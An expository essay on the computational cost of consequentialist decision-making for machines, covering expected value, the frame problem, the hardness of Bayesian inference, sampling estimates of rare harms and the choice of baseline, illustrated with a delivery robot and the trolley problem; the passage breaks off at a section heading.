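# The computational cost of judging acts by their consequences: predicting outcomes, attributing causes and adding up effects

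## What a machine has to work out when it judges acts by their outcomes

Consequentialism is the family of views in moral philosophy on which the rightness of an act depends only on the value of outcomes. Its best-known member is utilitarianism, the doctrine of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. In its classic form, an act is right if it produces a greater balance of pleasure over pain, summed over everyone, than any other act open to the agent. To apply such a view, the agent has to know what it could do, what would follow from each act, and how good each result would be for everyone concerned. People do this roughly and by habit, but a machine needs an explicit procedure. One can then ask how many steps the procedure takes and how fast that number grows as the situation gets larger.

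The worry that judging acts by their outcomes takes more calculation than anyone can do is older than machine ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* reports the usual objection that utilitarianism seems to require agents to calculate all the consequences of each act, for every person, for all time. Most consequentialists reply that they offer a criterion of rightness, which states what makes acts right without saying how agents should choose them. A designer who wants a machine to follow the principle, even approximately, still has to specify what the machine computes.

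### Variants that change the calculation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a theorist can keep some and drop others. *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) discusses such choices as "free variables" that the designer of a moral machine would have to set. Some of them barely affect how much the machine has to compute. For example, it has to measure one quantity per person whether it counts pleasure or satisfied preferences. Other choices change the amount or kind of computation.

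One of these is the choice between actual and expected outcomes. Suppose that Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes. If actual consequences settle the matter, she acted wrongly, though perhaps blamelessly. If likely consequences settle it, she did nothing wrong. No machine can read off the actual outcome before it acts, so a machine that chooses in advance works with expected value, which Effective Altruism Concepts defines as the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes:

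EV(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · V(s)

Here *a* is an option, meaning an act or plan open to the agent, including doing nothing. Each *s* is a world state, which specifies every variable the model uses to describe the world at one time. P gives the probability of the state if the agent takes the option, and V gives the state's value. The sum has one term when the outcome is certain, but it can have 2ᵏ terms when the outcome depends on *k* yes-or-no facts the machine does not know.

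The value V(s) comes from a welfare function, which combines the situations of all individuals into one value for the world state. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, Gips (1991) wrote the common form as Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ measures how well person *i* fares and wᵢ is that person's weight. Equal weights give utilitarianism. An egoist robot gives itself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, which Gips notes makes the calculations easier. A designer concerned with justice can give more weight to people who are badly off, but the machine must then identify those people before it computes the sum. Using the average instead of the total takes one extra division, and it can change the ranking of the options only when they lead to populations of different sizes.

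Some consequentialists reject adding up values because they accept G. E. Moore's principle that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. For example, a world with a crime and its punishment may be better than a world with the crime alone, even though the punishment adds pain. A machine following this view must separately evaluate each whole state it meets, unless its designer supplies a compact rule other than addition.

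What the machine has to work out also depends on how good an act has to be. Under a maximizing view, the act must be the best option, so the machine has to rule out every alternative. Under a satisficing view, the act only has to be good enough, so the machine may stop at the first option that passes. Progressive consequentialism requires the agent to leave the world better than it would be if the agent did nothing, so each judgement compares the state that follows the act with the state that follows inaction. Scalar consequentialism ranks acts from better to worse without judging them right or wrong.

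Another variant would shorten the prediction by counting only proximate consequences, in the legal sense. Suppose I give a friend steak knives, the pattern on the handles reminds her of something her husband did, and she stabs him to death. On the traditional view, his death is a consequence of my gift because it would not have happened without it. On this variant, her voluntary act breaks the causal chain, so I need not predict beyond it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the variant as worth exploring but says that no developed version is known. A machine using it would have less to predict but would have to decide where each causal chain breaks.

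### One delivery, task by task

Gips listed four things that a consequentialist robot could have: a way to describe the situation, a way to generate possible actions, a way to predict what each action would lead to, and a way to evaluate the result. The robot then picks the action with the best result. The list is too short for many principles because it leaves out the state that an outcome is compared with and the question of who or what caused an effect.

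A small example involves all the tasks. A delivery robot is at a depot with a hot lunch for a customer, Ana. It can take a short route along a narrow pavement, where a wheelchair user, Ben, may have to wait for it to pass, or a longer route through a park. If it stays at the depot, a courier on foot will bring the lunch later, and it will be cold. The values below are invented.

| Option | Predicted state | Value for Ana | Expected value for Ben | Sum |
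|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | Lunch hot; even chance that Ben waits, at a cost of 4 | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| Park | Lunch lukewarm; nobody waits | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Stay | Lunch cold; nobody waits | 3 | 0 | 3 |

*Listing the options.* Even in this small example, the three rows omit some of the robot's options. It could also leave five minutes later, or start along the pavement and turn back on seeing Ben. If the way to Ana's door passed ten junctions with two exits each, the robot would have 1,024 routes to list.

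*Predicting the state after each.* The robot needs a model of how fast food cools and how often Ben is out at noon. It also needs a horizon, the number of time steps over which it traces consequences. The predictions in the table end at Ana's door. With a longer horizon, the robot would also have to predict whether Ben's wait makes him miss a bus.

*Choosing a baseline.* The baseline is the state with which the outcome is compared. Before the robot acts, Ana has no lunch, which is worth 0. If the robot had done nothing, she would have had a cold lunch, worth 3. If the robot is slow and delivers a lunch worth 2, Ana is better off than she was before but worse off than if it had done nothing. The choice of baseline doesn't affect how a maximizer ranks its options, because a fixed baseline subtracts the same number from each one. But a principle that forbids harm can't be applied until someone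 chooses the baseline against which "worse off" is measured.

*Attributing effects.* A robot with a rule against causing delay to pedestrians has to work out which delays it causes. Suppose it takes the pavement and Ben waits. By the but-for test, an act caused an effect if the effect would not have occurred without the act, so the robot caused the wait if the way would otherwise have been clear. If a parked van would have held Ben up just as long, the robot did not cause the wait by this test, even though it was also in his way. A maximizer does not need to work out what caused the wait. With the van there, Ben's wait is part of the predicted outcome of every option, so it makes no difference to the choice.

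*Valuing the state across individuals.* With equal weights, the pavement scores 8 and the park 7. If Ben's welfare counts double, the pavement falls to 6 and the park is better.

When comparing the options, the maximizer with equal weights takes the pavement. A satisficer with a threshold of 5 that happens to examine the park first takes the park without examining anything else. Judged by actual outcomes, the pavement was right if Ben stayed at home, since its value was then 10, but wrong if he was there, since its value was then 6 and the park's was 7.

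### Measuring the cost

All this takes a few dozen arithmetical operations. The difficulty of larger cases depends on how fast that number grows. Computer scientists measure a procedure by the number of elementary steps it takes on an input of size *n*, where *n* is the length of the input. They count steps rather than seconds because, as Stenseke (2023) points out in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, a computer from the 1960s and a modern one need the same number of steps to run the same algorithm, however different their speeds. O(*n*) means that the number of steps grows no faster than in proportion to *n*, and O(2ⁿ) means that it grows no faster than doubling each time *n* increases by one, in both cases up to a constant factor.

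Suppose a dispatcher offers the robot 30 optional errands, which it can combine in 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 ways. If the errands do not affect one another, the robot needs only 30 evaluations, because it can look at each errand by itself and keep those that do some good. But errands can interact, as when two of them bring lunch to the same household, or a third drains the battery that the other two need. The robot then can't work out the value of a combination from the separate values of its errands. Stenseke gives the example of a salad bar, where sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each score above 9 on a scale that goes up to 10, but score −10 together. A diner who imagined one salad per second would need about 34 years to go through every combination of 30 ingredients.

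| Choices | Steps, one at a time | Steps, every pair | Steps, every combination | Time for every combination at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 30 | 435 | 1,073,741,824 | 1 second |
| 50 | 50 | 1,225 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 60 | 60 | 1,770 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |

Checking every possible salad from 60 ingredients would take 37 billion years at one salad per second, not at a billion per second as Stenseke states. A machine a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more ingredients in the same time.

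These figures are for exhaustive search, which is one procedure among many. Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by how many steps the best possible procedure would need, which is harder to work out. A problem is tractable if some procedure solves it in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input size *n*, such as *n* or *n*³. Five classes recur in the literature on moral machines, and the robot's errands can illustrate each of them.

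- **P** contains the yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time. An example is whether a street map contains a route from the depot to Ana's door shorter than two kilometres.
- **NP** contains the yes-or-no problems in which a machine can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. Given a list of parcels, do some of them weigh exactly 40 kilograms together? Finding such a load may be hard, but anyone who is handed one can add up the weights.
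- **co-NP** is the mirror image, with short proofs of "no". Is it true that no selection of parcels weighs exactly 40 kilograms? A single selection that does refutes the claim.
- **#P** contains problems of counting the solutions that NP problems ask about: how many selections weigh exactly 40 kilograms? Probabilities lead here. If each customer cancels on the toss of a fair coin, the chance that the remaining load weighs 40 kilograms is this count divided by 2ⁿ.
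- **PSPACE** contains the yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Suppose the robot and a rival courier claim errands in turn. Whether the robot can secure a given total whatever the rival does is a problem of this sort, since a machine can play through the sequences of moves one after another and reuse the same memory.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for that problem would yield a fast method for the whole class. A hard problem that also belongs to the class is complete for it. The parcel problem is NP-complete. Every problem in P is also in NP and co-NP, and both lie inside PSPACE. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it, so an NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time procedure unless P and NP are the same.

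If a machine can quickly compute the worth of a given combination of errands, "Is there a combination worth at least *t*?" is an NP question. "Is this combination the best?" is a co-NP question, because one better combination proves that the answer is no. A satisficer, which accepts any option that is good enough, has to find a combination worth at least *t*. A maximizer can find the highest attainable value by repeating the NP question with different values of *t*, halving the range each time. Settling for less than the best therefore isn't guaranteed to save work. It does when the threshold is low enough for many options to pass, but in the worst case the satisficer searches as long as the maximizer.

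Hardness results of this kind usually describe the worst case, the input of each size that takes longest to solve, and particular inputs can be far easier. If all the parcels weigh whole kilograms, the robot can keep a table of which totals from 0 to 40 it can reach, update it once per parcel, and finish in about 40*n* steps. The problem becomes hard again only when the weights and the target have many digits. These results also depend on how the input is written, because running time is measured against the input's length. If the robot receives a table with a value for each of the 2³⁰ combinations of errands, it can find the best by reading the table once, in time proportional to the input. The exponential running time appears when a short description replaces the table. For example, if only pairs of errands interact, 30 single values and 435 pair values describe the whole problem, but finding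 the best combination from such a description is still NP-hard in general.

### Where the question came from

Early writers on machine ethics recognized this burden but did not measure it. At a workshop in Florida in May 1991, Gips acknowledged that it would be extremely hard to program a robot to predict the consequences of its actions. He set that problem aside because he considered the evaluation function to be the ethical part of the system. His concern with that function was how a robot could predict pleasure or well-being in a form that it could add up, or even compare, across individuals. He also noted that a utilitarian robot would have to consider at every moment what would do most for general well-being, weighing a restaurant meal against food for starving children.

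Colin Allen and Gary Varner began by asking whether theories such as Kant's or Bentham's could be computed at all. Later, with Jason Zinser, they coined the phrase "artificial moral agents" in 2000, according to Wallach (2007) in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*. Wallach held that some ethical theories are "more computationally tractable than others", and he listed calculating consequences and managing computational looping among the problems of building a machine around a theory. He gave no growth rate for either problem. He also thought machines had an advantage, because people cut calculation short with rules of thumb, while a computer that handles more information could in principle consider more courses of action in more depth.

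Wallach and Allen continued the discussion in their book *Moral Machines*. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought its chapter on building ethical theories into software owed more to philosophy than to engineering. A formal treatment already existed by then. *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005) derived time complexities for hedonist, consequentialist and deontological ways of evaluating an act. It dates from July 2005, two months after Wallach's article reached its journal.

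## Predicting the state of the world after an act

Gips set prediction aside as extremely hard. Parts of it are easy, and the hard parts are hard for different reasons.

### Describing a state and updating it

The delivery robot's world state could have one variable for the robot's position, another for the temperature of the lunch, and others for whether the park gate is open and whether Ben is on the pavement. If all the variables are yes-or-no, *n* variables give 2ⁿ possible states. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

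If the present state is known, the machine needs to store only that state, as a list of 300 values. Suppose it has to predict what happens if the robot opens the park gate, and the result is certain. The machine checks that the robot is at the gate and that the gate is unlocked, then changes one value from "closed" to "open" and leaves the other 299 alone. Keeping the old state for comparison requires copying the list first, which takes 300 steps. The total of 2³⁰⁰ possible states matters only when a procedure has to consider many of them, for example because the present state is unknown.

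### The frame problem

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes pointed out that this simple update is awkward to express in logic. Their frame problem was how to describe the effects of acts without also writing down everything that each act leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two formulas: an object has a given colour after someone paints it that colour, and an object is in a given place after someone moves it there. If someone paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden, the formulas imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because they leave open whether moving an object changes its colour.

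The obvious remedy is to add frame axioms, such as "moving an object does not change its colour" and "painting an object does not change its position". Most acts leave most properties alone, so M acts and N properties require almost M × N frame axioms. A robot with 100 acts and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000. These axioms are tedious for the designer to write, but their number grows only polynomially, so the frame problem in this form never made prediction intractable.

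Logicians wanted to replace the frame axioms with one general rule, the common sense law of inertia, which is to assume that an act leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because in classical logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. If the designer later adds that moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour, the earlier conclusion that the colour stayed the same must be withdrawn. Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel conclusions, but these also had problems. In the Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a person. The expected result is that the person dies, but a logic that simply prefers as few changes as possible also accepts a story in which the gun becomes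 unloaded during the wait and the person survives, because each story contains exactly one change after the loading.

Later formalisms avoid this. Raymond Reiter's, for instance, uses one formula per property, which lists everything that can change it. An object is blue after an act if the act painted it blue, or if it was blue before and the act did not paint it another colour. This takes N formulas instead of M × N, and their total length grows with the number of actual effects. The method assumes that the designer's list of causes is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved", although a full solution also has to handle simultaneous acts, chance, continuous change and indirect effects.

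### Indirect effects

When the robot drives to Ana's door, the lunch in its compartment goes with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which a robot takes a cup from a cupboard and the spoon in the cup comes too. The ramification problem is how to derive such indirect effects. The designer can't simply add them to the description of the act, because they depend on the state. For example, driving moves the lunch only if the lunch is on board.

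Suppose the designer adds a constraint that anything in the compartment is wherever the robot is. After the drive, the constraint holds if the lunch has arrived at Ana's door, but also if the lunch fell out and is still at the depot. Each outcome involves one further change, so the law of inertia doesn't rule out either. The designer has to supply a direction of causation, such as "when the robot moves, its contents move". If each rule of this kind sets one variable from others and the rules form no loops, the machine can apply each rule once, in causal order. A thousand rules then take a thousand applications, however indirect the effects. With arbitrary constraints and no direction, the machine has to search for a state that satisfies them all, and even deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

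*Cognitive Wheels*, by the philosopher Dennett, tells a well-known story about indirect effects. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 had in its memory that the bomb was also on the wagon, but it had not worked out that the bomb would come along. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off while R1D1 is still deducing irrelevant ones, such as that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The designers tell their next robot to ignore irrelevant implications, but it does nothing except identify implications to ignore.

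One rule about containers and their contents would have saved R1, and applying it would have taken one step for each object on the wagon. R1D1, by contrast, fails because infinitely many true statements follow from any description of a state, and it has no point at which to stop deriving them. A machine that only computes the new values of a fixed list of variables stops at the end of the list.

### What remains of the problem of relevance

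Checking the whole list after every act takes time proportional to its length. With a billion variables and a billion checks per second, this takes one second per act, which is tractable in the technical sense but slow. Most symbolic programs avoid this with what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, changing only the parts of the description that the act affects. The robot with the cup updates the cup's position and the cupboard's contents, and it ignores any spoon because its goal does not involve one. This shortcut is riskier for a machine that judges acts by their outcomes for everyone. Such a machine must evaluate Ben's wait even though it has nothing to do with delivering lunch.

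Philosophers took the frame problem to be about relevance in general. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" are sensitive to relevance that depends on context. If the robot takes the cup out to make tea, the relevant effect is that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the relevant effect is that the shelf is now clear. A designer could write rules about what is relevant in each context, but the machine would then have to recognize the context from its relevant features. Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress.

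One reply is that people also overlook consequences, so it is acceptable for a machine with limited time to stop early and sometimes be wrong. Jerry Fodor objected that the designer still would not know where the machine should stop, and held that anything might turn out to be relevant to anything else. Fast retrieval does not solve this problem, because a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after someone has thought to search for them.

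Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, regards the philosophical objections as only superficially related to the original difficulty. The two are indeed separate problems for a consequentialist machine. Its welfare function determines which variables ultimately matter, namely those on which somebody's welfare depends. If its model records which variables influence which, the machine can trace the influences back from those variables and ignore everything it does not reach. This takes time proportional to the size of the model, so finding what is relevant within a model takes little computation. The open problem is which variables the model should have.

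Fodor's example of the "fridgeon" shows how much depends on that choice. Any particle is a fridgeon whenever Fodor's fridge is on, so switching off the fridge changes a property of every particle in the universe. A designer avoids updating every particle by using one variable for the fridge, but no logical principle requires this. A model can also have too few variables. If the robot's model has none for Ben, no amount of computation will let the robot predict his wait.

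### Uncertain outcomes

A machine that is unsure of the present state, or of what its act will do, needs probabilities. The 2ⁿ states now become a practical problem, because a table with a probability for each state of 300 yes-or-no variables would not fit in any memory. A Bayesian network is a shorter description. It is a diagram in which arrows lead to each variable from its "parents", the variables that directly influence it, and no path of arrows returns to its starting point. Each variable also has a small table with its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of a complete state:

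P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Πᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

Stenseke builds such a network for the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will hit five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one. The network has eight yes-or-no variables: whether it is a public holiday, whether it is raining, whether at least two operators are at work, whether they are stressed, whether there is a runaway trolley, whether someone pulls the lever, whether the trolley is on course to hit the five, and whether it is on course to hit the one. The number of operators depends on the holiday, their stress depends on the holiday, the rain and the number of operators, and so on through to the collisions. The network needs 22 separate probabilities, compared with 255 for a full table.

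To evaluate pulling the lever, the machine needs the probability of each collision if it pulls. It sets the lever variable and removes the arrow from the trolley to the lever, because its own decision is not evidence that a trolley is coming. In Stenseke's formula, both collisions depend only on the lever, so once the lever is set, the network predicts the same chance of hitting the five people whether or not there is a runaway trolley. Adding an arrow from the trolley to each collision corrects this error and raises the number of probabilities from 22 to 26. Leaving out arrows reduces the computation needed to use a network but can make its predictions wrong.

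In a network this small, the machine can compute any probability exactly by adding up the probabilities of the states. For networks in general, Stenseke reports that exact inference is #P-complete. As with the parcels whose customers cancel on the toss of a coin, an exact probability amounts to a count. Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* uses a construction that extends this to any condition built from *n* coin tosses using "and", "or" and "not". For example, Ben may be stranded if both ramps are closed and the attendant is away, which is one combination in eight. The probability still amounts to a count even if the machine knows the present state perfectly and is uncertain only about what happens next.

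The most probable explanation is the most likely setting of all the remaining variables, given those the machine has observed. The yes-or-no version of the problem of finding it is NP-complete. Shimony showed in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994) that finding it stays hard even when the network's description is only linear in *n*. This matters for diagnosis, but a machine that maximizes expected value does not need the most likely outcome. A person who crosses a quiet road with their eyes shut will most likely arrive safely, but the small chance of being hit is still a good reason not to do it.

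Many networks are much easier than the worst case. Suppose the chance of rain is 1/4, and Ben goes out with probability 0.2 if it rains and 0.6 if it does not. The chance that he is out is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5. If the chance that he has to wait depends only on whether he is out, the machine can calculate it from this result without using the weather again. In a chain of *n* variables with *v* values each, this method takes on the order of *nv*² steps. For 100 yes-or-no variables, that is about 400 multiplications, compared with about 10³⁰ complete states.

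Where paths branch and join again, the machine must track several variables together. The treewidth of a network measures how far it is from being a tree. For *n* variables with *v* possible values each and treewidth *w*, the computation takes roughly *n* × *v*ʷ⁺¹ steps. A thousand yes-or-no variables take about two million steps at treewidth 10, but about 2 × 10¹⁵ at treewidth 40. According to Kwisthout, exact inference is tractable when treewidth is low and each variable has few possible values, and low treewidth is also necessary if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds. A designer can always draw a network with low treewidth, but Stenseke warns that it may then misrepresent what causes what.

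### Approximate predictions

Stenseke thinks that settling for approximate probabilities does not help, because no tractable procedure can be expected to yield "precise or even approximate solutions for arbitrary graphs". This claim is too strong when a machine is only predicting what its act would lead to. Kwisthout distinguishes cases by whether the machine has to take account of evidence about hidden facts and by how it measures error. If the true probability is 0.30, an absolute error of 0.01 allows estimates from 0.29 to 0.31. A relative error of 10% allows estimates within about a tenth of the true probability, however small that probability is.

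| What the machine has to estimate | Exactly | Within a fixed absolute error | Within a fixed relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of an act, with no evidence to interpret | #P-hard | Cheap by random sampling | NP-hard |
| Result of an act, given evidence about hidden facts | #P-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The cheap case uses forward sampling. The machine takes the variables in causal order and draws a value for each at random, using the probabilities that go with the values it has already drawn for the parents. One pass is a rollout, a single simulated run of the world forward from the act. The machine repeats this and averages the values of the resulting states. If each value lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the average of N independent rollouts is off by ε or more:

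P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the machine needs 18,445 rollouts. The number of variables does not appear in the formula, so a larger world or a longer horizon makes each rollout longer but does not increase the number needed. Reducing the chance of a larger error to one in a million takes about 73,000 rollouts, or about four times as many. Reducing the error itself by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many. At 95% confidence, an error of 0.1 takes 185 rollouts, and an error of 0.001 takes about 1.8 million.

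Many decisions need little precision. In the delivery example, the park is certain to be worth 7, while the pavement is worth 10 or 6 with equal chances. To see that the pavement is better on average, the robot has to estimate its average value to within 1, a quarter of the distance between 6 and 10. Thirty rollouts are enough to do this with 95% confidence.

None of this contradicts the #P result. In the example of the ramps, an exact answer for *n* coin tosses distinguishes a probability of zero from one of 1/2ⁿ, but sampling with an error of 0.01 does not. Kwisthout notes that absolute approximation is hard if the permitted error shrinks exponentially with *n*, and easy if it shrinks only polynomially. This is compatible with a later hardness result. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2019) proves that tolerating a small additive error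 in the number of solutions does not make the problem easier. An error of 1,000 solutions among 2¹⁰⁰ combinations is an error of about 10⁻²⁷ in the probability, and the robot doesn't need such precision.

### Inferring a hidden present

The table's second row applies when the robot observes an effect and has to infer its causes before it can predict anything. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that it is NP-hard to estimate a probability given evidence with any guaranteed absolute error below 1/2. A machine that always answers 0.5 is never wrong by more than 1/2, so no efficient procedure can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than that machine. Kwisthout notes that their proof needs only one piece of evidence and at most three parents per variable. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) reports that the result also holds for random methods, unless they can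 solve every NP problem quickly, which few researchers believe.

To see why, suppose that a light comes on exactly when *n* hidden switches meet some complicated condition, and the robot sees that the light is on. Suppose also that it could estimate the probability that switch 1 is up with an error below 1/2. An estimate of 0.5 or more would show that the switch could be up, and a lower one would show that it could be down. The robot could fix switch 1 accordingly and go on to switch 2. After *n* estimates it would have a setting that turns on the light, and finding such a setting is NP-hard.

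Forward sampling has the same difficulty. The machine can simulate the past as well and discard every rollout that does not match what it has observed. If it has 30 independent observations, each of which had a 50% chance of turning out otherwise, only one rollout in 2³⁰ matches them all. To keep 18,445 rollouts, it would have to run about 2 × 10¹³. But if the robot sees that a ramp is closed, and no hidden variable influences the ramp, it only has to set that variable and simulate forward.

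Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, traced the hardness to extreme probabilities, those arbitrarily close to 0. Without them, a fast random method can guarantee a bound even on the relative error, provided there are few pieces of evidence. The condition depends on the ratio between the highest and lowest probability that a variable's value has under different settings of its parents. A sensor that detects Ben with probability 0.9 when he is there, and gives a false alarm with probability 0.1 when he is not, has a ratio of 9. For a perfect sensor the ratio is infinite. Huggins concludes that determinism is "the enemy", because a network with strict rules can encode a logical puzzle and a noisy one cannot. But many everyday facts, such as the fact that a locked gate stops every wheelchair, are close to strict rules.

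Hidden facts are also a problem for moral machines that don't judge acts by their consequences. A robot with a simple rule against blocking wheelchair users would still have to infer from its sensors whether Ben is there.

### Rare harms

Relative error is hard to guarantee even when there is no evidence to interpret. An estimate with a guaranteed relative error has to be exactly zero if the event is impossible and above zero if it is possible. Computing such an estimate therefore shows whether the event can happen at all, which is already NP-hard to determine for the condition that strands Ben.

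The machine's rollouts may never include the harm. Suppose an act has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. A sample of 18,445 rollouts will contain no death about 98% of the time. The machine needs about three million rollouts for a 95% chance that at least one contains a death, and about 384 million to estimate the probability to within 10%. It can't always work out the required number in advance. Dagum and Chavez point out in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (1993) that this number is finite only if the event is possible, so even determining whether it is finite is NP-hard.

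Whether an absolute error of 0.01 is acceptable for a risk this small depends on how bad the harm is. Suppose that the pavement route carries this risk, the park route does not, and the designer values a death at −10,000,000. The risk then lowers the pavement's expected value from 8 to −2, so the robot should go through the park. A robot that ran 18,445 rollouts would probably see no death and choose the pavement. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but the values now span about ten million, so an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes an error of about 100,000.

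A machine can estimate such a risk with less computation. If a death requires three independent failures, each with a chance of one in a hundred, the machine can estimate the three chances separately and multiply them. This takes about 340,000 rollouts in total, compared with 384 million rollouts of the whole accident for the same 10% precision. The machine can also use programs that search for solutions to logical formulas. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a method that calls such a program repeatedly to estimate the number of solutions within a given relative error. The number of calls grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. Each call can take exponential time in the worst case, but these programs have improved greatly over three decades and are often fast in practice. The method can also take evidence into account, since a conditional probability is the ratio of two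 unconditional ones.

Both methods still need a model in which the accident can happen. If the robot learned its model from records of past deliveries, those records may not include such an accident.

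## Choosing what the outcome is compared with

A machine can give a value to the state it predicts would follow an act, but to judge whether the act is right, harmful or an improvement, it has to compare that state with at least one other. That can be the state before the act, the state that would have followed inaction, or the states that would follow every other option. These comparisons need different predictions and can lead to opposite verdicts on the same act.

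### The trolley in numbers

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel write the trolley problem in a form that a planning program can process. Their model has four variables: the positions of the lever and the trolley, whether the five people are alive, and whether the one person is alive. The bystander can pull the lever at time 0. At time 1 the trolley moves by itself onto whichever track the lever selects, and at time 2 it kills whoever is there. The survival of the five is worth 5 and their death −5, while the survival of the one is worth 1 and his death −1. All other facts are worth 0, and the value of a state is the sum of the values of its facts.

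| State | The five | The one | Value | Compared with the initial state | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 | – |
| After pulling the lever | 5 | −1 | 4 | −2 | +8 |
| After doing nothing | −5 | 1 | −4 | −10 | 0 |

Both options leave the world worse than the bystander found it, so a rule against doing that would forbid both and give no guidance. But pulling the lever is better than doing nothing by 8. The utilitarian principle of Lindner and colleagues permits a plan only if no reachable final state has a higher value, so it permits pulling the lever and forbids doing nothing.

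The bystander has only two options here, so comparing an act with inaction is the same as comparing it with every alternative. Suppose he could also derail the trolley without hurting anyone, which would leave the value at 6. Pulling the lever would still be better than doing nothing by 8, but a maximizer would now have to derail the trolley. Progressive consequentialism, which requires only an improvement on inaction, would permit either pulling the lever or derailing the trolley.

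The comparisons also differ in how much computation they need. The machine needs one prediction to compare an act with the initial state, because it already has a description of the present. It needs two predictions to compare the act with inaction, however many other options there are. It has to rule out every alternative to show that the act is the best option.

### Why the initial state drops out of the ranking

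Write V(a) and V(b) for the values of the states after options *a* and *b*, and V(s₀) for the value of the initial state. Then

[V(a) − V(s₀)] − [V(b) − V(s₀)] = V(a) − V(b)

In the trolley model, the values of the two options differ by 8 whether or not the value of the initial state is subtracted from each, since −2 − (−10) = 4 − (−4) = 8. Any fixed baseline cancels in the same way. This also holds for expected values, even if the machine is unsure of the present state, because its uncertainty about the present is the same for every option. A maximizer therefore doesn't need to work out how good the world is now.

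Subtracting a constant from the rewards can still help a machine that learns by trial and error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this for policy-gradient methods, in which a program adjusts the probabilities of its acts according to the rewards that follow them. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the act leaves the average adjustment unchanged but can make individual adjustments vary much less. Suppose a program with one adjustable number tries two acts equally often, and they earn 104 and 96. Each trial of the better act pushes the program towards that act with a strength of 52, and each trial of the worse act pushes it towards the worse act with a strength of 48, so the average push is 2 towards the better act. If the program first subtracts 100 from each reward, every trial pushes it towards the better act with a strength of 2.

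The cancellation fails when a machine treats losses differently from gains. Suppose it counts each person's loss ten times as heavily as an equal gain. If it measures losses from the initial state, pulling the lever scores −20 and doing nothing scores −100, so it pulls the lever. If it measures them from inaction, pulling the lever gains 10 for the five and loses 2 for the one, which gives 10 − 20 = −10. Doing nothing scores 0, so the machine lets the five die. Its predictions and values are the same in both cases, so the change of baseline alone reverses its choice.

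### What the initial state is still good for

The machine can use the initial state to avoid recomputing the whole sum. In the planning formalism of Lindner and colleagues, each act has a "change set", which contains the facts that it sets in the current state. If the value of a state is a sum over facts, the machine only has to correct the old total:

V(new state) = V(old state) + Σ [u(new fact) − u(old fact)], summed over the changed facts

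When the bystander pulls the lever, the variables for the lever, the trolley and the one person change. The first two add nothing to the total either way, and the third goes from adding 1 to subtracting 1, so the total falls from 6 to 4. If the model also included a million people in other towns, the machine would still make only three corrections. It can rank the options without the old total by comparing the changes, −2 and −10. This shortcut works only if the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts, so a machine that follows Moore's principle about wholes and parts can't use it.

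The initial state also matters for some verdicts. Someone deciding how much help to send after the accident needs to know how much worse off people are than before, which doesn't establish whether the bystander harmed anyone. In an earlier version of their paper, Lindner and colleagues say that their utilitarian principle ignores the distinction between doing and allowing, so what the agent causes or intends makes no difference to it. Judging who did the harm therefore requires a test of causation.

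### A harm rule based on the initial state

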